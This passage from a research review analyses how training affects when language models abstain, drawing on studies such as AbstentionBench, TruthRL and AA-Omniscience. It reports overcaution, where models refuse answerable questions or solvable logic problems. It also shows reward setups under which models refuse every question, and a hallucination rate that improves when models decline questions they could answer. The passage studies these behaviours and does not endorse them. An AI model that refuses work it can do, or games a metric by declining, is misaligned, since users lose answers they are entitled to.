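Reinforcement learning can also make a model less likely to abstain. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on TimeQA, which asks questions such as who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. Each question comes with a document, and some questions have no correct answer. They then counted how often the models replied "No Answer" on three datasets without time-dependent questions. The table lists correct refusals first, then refusals of questions that had an answer.

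| Model and training | SQuAD v2 | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untuned | 1,266 / 1,047 | 36 / 267 | 18 / 103 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 1,052 / 665 | 43 / 161 | 28 / 133 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 / 4 | 5 / 1 | 8 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 193 / 19 | 7 / 44 | 17 / 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 1,062 / 330 | 33 / 134 | 42 / 92 |

SQuAD v2, a reading test, had 1,531 unanswerable questions. The small model refused 83% of them before training and fewer than 1% after reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning generalised partly. It increased correct refusals in every case except the small model on SQuAD, where correct refusals fell. Mistaken refusals fell by a larger proportion, so the share of that model's refusals that were correct rose from 55% to 61%.

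The reward may explain why this result differs so much from TruthRL's. Zhou and colleagues gave 1 for a correct refusal, up to 2 for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong answer or a mistaken refusal. Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, so a model that always refused would average 0.124 per question. A model that always answered would do better if it matched the answer key on just over 7% of the answerable questions. When the researchers raised the unanswerable share to half, the model refused every question. Always refusing then averages 0.5, and a model that always answered would need exact matches on half of the answerable questions to equal that, or somewhat fewer if it also got credit for partial matches.

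So the loss of abstention on other datasets probably comes from this reward and mix of questions, not from reinforcement learning itself. Testing a penalty for wrong answers would have settled this, but Zhou and colleagues did not do so. They report reinforcement learning results on the other datasets only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning also can't teach a model to abstain if the model never abstains during training. In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, the model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of responses, even when the prompt allowed it. With eight responses per question, only about one question in 400 would produce an abstention to reinforce. After training, the model solved 66% of the problems, up from 46%, but it never abstained and answered the rest incorrectly. Supervised training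 on refusals beforehand produced enough abstentions to reinforce, but reduced correct answers to between 21% and 35%.

The theory section described a model that stopped refusing unanswerable questions once the test prompts no longer told it to say "I don't know". This may have a similar cause. In its main experiments, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right was above 10%. This worked well for Qwen3-4B, whose errors on SimpleQA fell from 71% to 13%, while its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. On the unanswerable SelfAware questions, its accuracy rose from 54% to 97%.

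In the experiment with the missing instruction, half of the training prompts lacked it too. Perhaps the model never refused on those prompts, so the reward had no refusals to reinforce. The researchers did not test this explanation. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation.

### Errors held as confidently as facts

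A reward sets how confident a model should be before answering, so it should help most with errors the model is unsure about. Associated hallucinations are harder to reduce this way. In the counts by Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 associated hallucinations. If the model couldn't distinguish the two, its best estimate would be that each answer has a 71% chance of being right. It should then answer all 4,912 questions if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and refuse them all if the penalty is 3. No penalty would make it refuse only the errors. A real model may do somewhat better, since a probe could partly separate the two groups.

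Wei and colleagues' test of different abstention rewards offers an indirect check, although they didn't sort errors this way. They trained Llama3.1-8B on CRAG with documents to read, and kept the reward at +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
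| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again cut errors by 3.6 points but correct answers by 6.1 points, and accuracy on answered questions hardly improved. The first increase seems to have removed errors that the model could identify as doubtful. The model probably could not easily distinguish most of the remaining errors from correct answers.

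This is only an inference from three training runs, and the documents may have caused some of the errors. Jha and colleagues found no such plateau for Qwen on medical questions, where the accuracy of its answers rose from 67% to 82% when the reward for abstaining increased from 0 to 0.3. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the highest score, but that score favours a reward of 0 because it weights correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in exactly the same way.

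Training may also fail to correct the model's most consistent errors. If the model names Chicago as Obama's birthplace in all eight responses, each response earns −1. None is better or worse than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. A single "I don't know" among the eight would change this, since its advantage would be about +2.6, but a model confident in its answer rarely produces one.

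An and Xu's fine-grained reward could make these errors worse. If the model answers Chicago ten times out of ten, it earns the confidence reward for saying "sure" and loses it for saying "unsure". The accuracy reward doesn't correct this, because it depends on the answer, not the stated confidence. It can favour the right birthplace only if the model sometimes gives that answer.

Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL reduced overconfident hallucinations. They grouped responses by the model's confidence and found fewer wrong answers among the confident ones after training. But the confident group includes abstentions, and the comparison doesn't follow individual errors, so we can't tell whether the model learned to refuse questions it had confidently answered wrong or whether most of the improvement came from errors it was already less sure of.

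Reinforcement learning can make a model answer more questions correctly as well as change when it abstains. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two things, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 40% to 17%, mostly by raising correct answers from 50% to 69%, while abstentions rose only from 11% to 15%. A model that reasons before answering might also recall a second fact that contradicts its first guess, such as that Obama was born in Hawaii, which would give it a sign of error it didn't have when it read the question. Researchers could test this by repeating Cheang and colleagues' split experiment with reinforcement learning and counting refusals of associated hallucinations separately from refusals of correct answers.

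## Abstention in released models

Most of the experiments so far compared a model before and after a known change in its training. That is rarely possible with widely used commercial models, because developers publish little of their training data. Outsiders can measure how often a finished model abstains, but they usually can't tell which part of its training caused this.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

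*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask for a personal opinion. Others lack a necessary detail, leave the user's intention unclear or concern recent events, on which the training text may be out of date. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

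Hardly any of these questions test the gaps in parametric knowledge that refusal tuning targets. Those about recent events come closest, because the right response depends on when the model's training text ends.

A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out a problem with the question. The language model Llama 3.1 8B classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Abstention rates varied little with model size. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the unanswerable questions, averaged over the datasets.

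Training models to reason at length before answering made a large difference. The study included two open reasoning models along with the ordinary chat models that their developers had started from:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
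| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Abstention fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. The paper's headline figure of 24% is the average of only these two drops, so it is also in percentage points. The relative drops in correct abstentions were 30% and 39%.

The fall also occurred on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training should help most. For three of these datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and used it to produce an answer. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so in some of the failures the model had already expressed doubt before answering.

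Part of the fall may come from the test procedure, because inserting the words "Final Answer:" to end s1.1's reasoning may have pushed the model to answer. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek R1 Distill learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, about as often as the ordinary chat models, so reasoning models don't always abstain poorly. But nobody outside OpenAI can compare o1 with the same model before reasoning training.

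A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in ordinary and reasoning models, without much loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as the models' inability to reason about uncertainty. But the improvement shows that the models could recognise some unanswerable questions that they answered by default. The study only tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its rates don't describe current systems.

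### What each training stage did to Tülu

Tülu 3 is one of the few models whose abstention outsiders can track through training. Its developers started from Llama 3.1 base models and released a copy after each of three further stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Kirichenko and colleagues tested every copy. The table shows accuracy on answerable questions, followed by abstention on unanswerable ones.

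| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% / 44% | 50% / 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% / 43% | 70% / 57% |
| After preference optimisation | 74% / 53% | 79% / 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% / 51% | 79% / 66% |

Preference optimisation helped most, raising abstention by 10 points at both sizes. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one. The paper presents this drop as a sign that this kind of reward harms abstention, but it is far smaller than the 20- and 28-point losses in the reasoning models. Tülu's reinforcement learning stage may have been too short or too narrow to cause a similar loss, or something else in the reasoning models' training may have caused theirs.

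In the 8-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation tended to increase abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Such questions appear in 12 of the 20 datasets, which helps explain why average abstention didn't rise at that stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few examples of missing context.

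Tülu's training data did contain other kinds of abstention examples, taken from part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. AbstentionBench includes test questions from the same collection, so some of the measured improvement is in-domain. This overlap and the fall on missing context suggest that abstention spread only to questions fairly similar to the training examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* found a similar limit when refusals were added to fine-tuning data.

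However, CoCoNot's labels depend on the request, not on what the model knows, so the Tülu comparison can't show whether a developer could teach a finished chat model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

### Confidence and co-occurrence on Wikipedia

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect of spurious correlations in four released models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. In their experiment with invented biographies, they could set the strength of a correlation directly. For the released models, they estimated it from how often the people, places and other entities in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer.

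They asked each model every SimpleQA question ten times and took its most common answer. They then calculated

$$J=\frac{|A_q\cap A_a|}{|A_q\cup A_a|}$$

where *A<sub>q</sub>* is the set of articles that mention the entities in the question and *A<sub>a</sub>* is the set that mention those in the answer. If 100 articles mention the first, 50 mention the second and 30 mention both, *J* is 30 divided by 120, or 0.25. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by this score.

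As co-occurrence rose, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. Wang and colleagues also tested hallucination detectors that use answer probabilities, attention and hidden states. They ran these on the two smaller models but not on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. Every detector got worse as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest co-occurrence.

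The rise in confidence is weak evidence for spurious correlations. The groups include correct answers as well as wrong ones, and entities often appear together because they are related. A model that knows well-documented facts should be more confident and more accurate about them. Plotting confidence for wrong answers alone would show whether co-occurrence makes models more confident in their mistakes.

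The detector results are more informative because they compare right and wrong answers within each group. They suggest that errors are harder to recognise when the question and answer are strongly associated, as Cheang and colleagues found for associated hallucinations. But the association may not be the cause, because questions in the highest group may also differ in topic, the kind of answer they require, or other ways. Wikipedia is also only a rough guide to a model's training data.

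One of the errors shows how hard it is to identify the source of a wrong answer. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has a co-occurrence score of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on a general link between the profession and the association.

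But Adve's own name also has a higher score with the wrong society (0.0006) than with the right one (0.0002). The model may have guessed from her profession, or it may have learned a link between her and the wrong society. Comparing the scores of the wrong and right answers across all errors would at least show how often the wrong answer scores higher.

### Abstaining on problems a model can solve

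A released model can also abstain because of how a question is presented. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic problems that all had definite answers. They asked whether a conclusion was true or false, then repeated the problems with "Unknown" as a third option. The current version of the paper covers three commercial models from 2026 and uses 500 problems from FLD, a set of artificial proofs, and 500 from FOLIO, whose problems are in everyday language. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

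| Model and dataset | Correct without the option | Correct with it | Chose "Unknown" | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
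| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

Correct answers fell by 19.8 points on average. The models treated even a meaningless third option as a way to abstain. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. On ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" had little effect.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and retested the models on the problems they had declined. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%, so they could solve some of these problems. If they guessed blindly whenever they couldn't solve a problem, they solved about a third of them.

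The abstentions were far from random, so the researchers overstate these results when they conclude that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. Averaged over the six rows, wrong answers fell from about 21% to 6%, while correct ones fell from 79% to 59%. Random abstention on the same number of problems would have removed about 7 points of wrong answers and 27 points of correct ones. The models were also less accurate on the problems they had declined than on the full set, and they abstained more often on longer proofs.

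In both datasets, "unknown" is also the correct label for other problems, whose premises don't settle the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may therefore answer "unknown" because it wrongly concludes that none exists, rather than to admit ignorance. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, their answers attributed it to the problem in at least 94.6% of cases. This could explain why the option had so little effect on multiple-choice questions, which don't ask whether something can be proved.

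In the small Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, but the gap largely closed in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives the same training signal for abstaining on impossible problems as on merely difficult ones, but they didn't test this explanation by changing the training data.

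### Current results on factual questions

AbstentionBench and the logic problems provide little evidence about factual recall, which most refusal-tuning studies measure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.

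The company behind the test, Artificial Analysis, released a revised version in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks models by net score and by accuracy. It also ranks them by a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. If *N* is the net score and *H* the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of correct answers is

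$$c=\frac{N+H}{1+H}$$

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The table gives the published figures and others calculated from them, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model and setting | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
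| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude gave about 9 points more correct answers than Gemini and 17 points more wrong ones. Gemini is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. These results are for particular settings, and the Claude entry includes a fallback, so another model may have answered some of the questions.

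The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. It is easily confused with the share of answers that are wrong, which for Claude is about a quarter. The rate also falls when a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. For example, a model that gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong has a rate of 100%. If it starts refusing 20 of the questions it had got right, the rate drops to 67%, although it still makes 40 errors.

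A model can therefore reach a very low rate while leaving many questions unanswered. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate in the new version, at 4%. But its net score was not among the top three, which means that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered about half or more. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate on the original set of questions, at 1%. With about 1 billion parameters, it can hold far less knowledge than the leading systems, so it probably reached that rate by declining nearly every question.

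### Why fewer errors don't reveal refusal tuning

Every response is correct, wrong or something else, such as a refusal, so a fall in wrong answers must equal the net rise in the other two categories combined. Refusal tuning mainly affects the third category, but wrong answers can also fall because a model has learned more facts and answers more questions correctly.

Results on the original AA-Omniscience questions illustrate both effects. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56%. If the model's net score was still 13, about 43% of its responses were wrong and it declined very few questions. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached a net score of 43 and answered 65% of questions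 correctly, which implies that it answered 22% wrongly and declined or partly answered 13%.

Claude Fable 5's wrong-answer rate was about 21 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. About 9 of those points correspond to more correct answers and 12 to more refusals or partial answers. Even the 12 points can't be attributed to refusal tuning, because the models come from different companies and differ in pre-training and many other ways. Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers or an instruction in the prompt could also produce more refusals without any "I don't know" labels.

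The totals also don't show how closely a model's refusals match the questions it would get wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon may be able to answer as many questions correctly as Claude Fable 5.1 but decline some of them, or it may be able to answer fewer and decline almost only questions it would get wrong. Both fit the 59% of correct answers. Measuring over-refusal would require the same model's answers from before tuning, which a leaderboard doesn't contain.

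A developer's models can also become more or less cautious from one generation to the next. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at the launch of the test to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Less than a year later, Anthropic led on accuracy with a model that answered wrongly far more often than it declined. To identify the cause of such a shift, researchers would need to compare one model's responses before and after abstention training, using the same questions and prompt.
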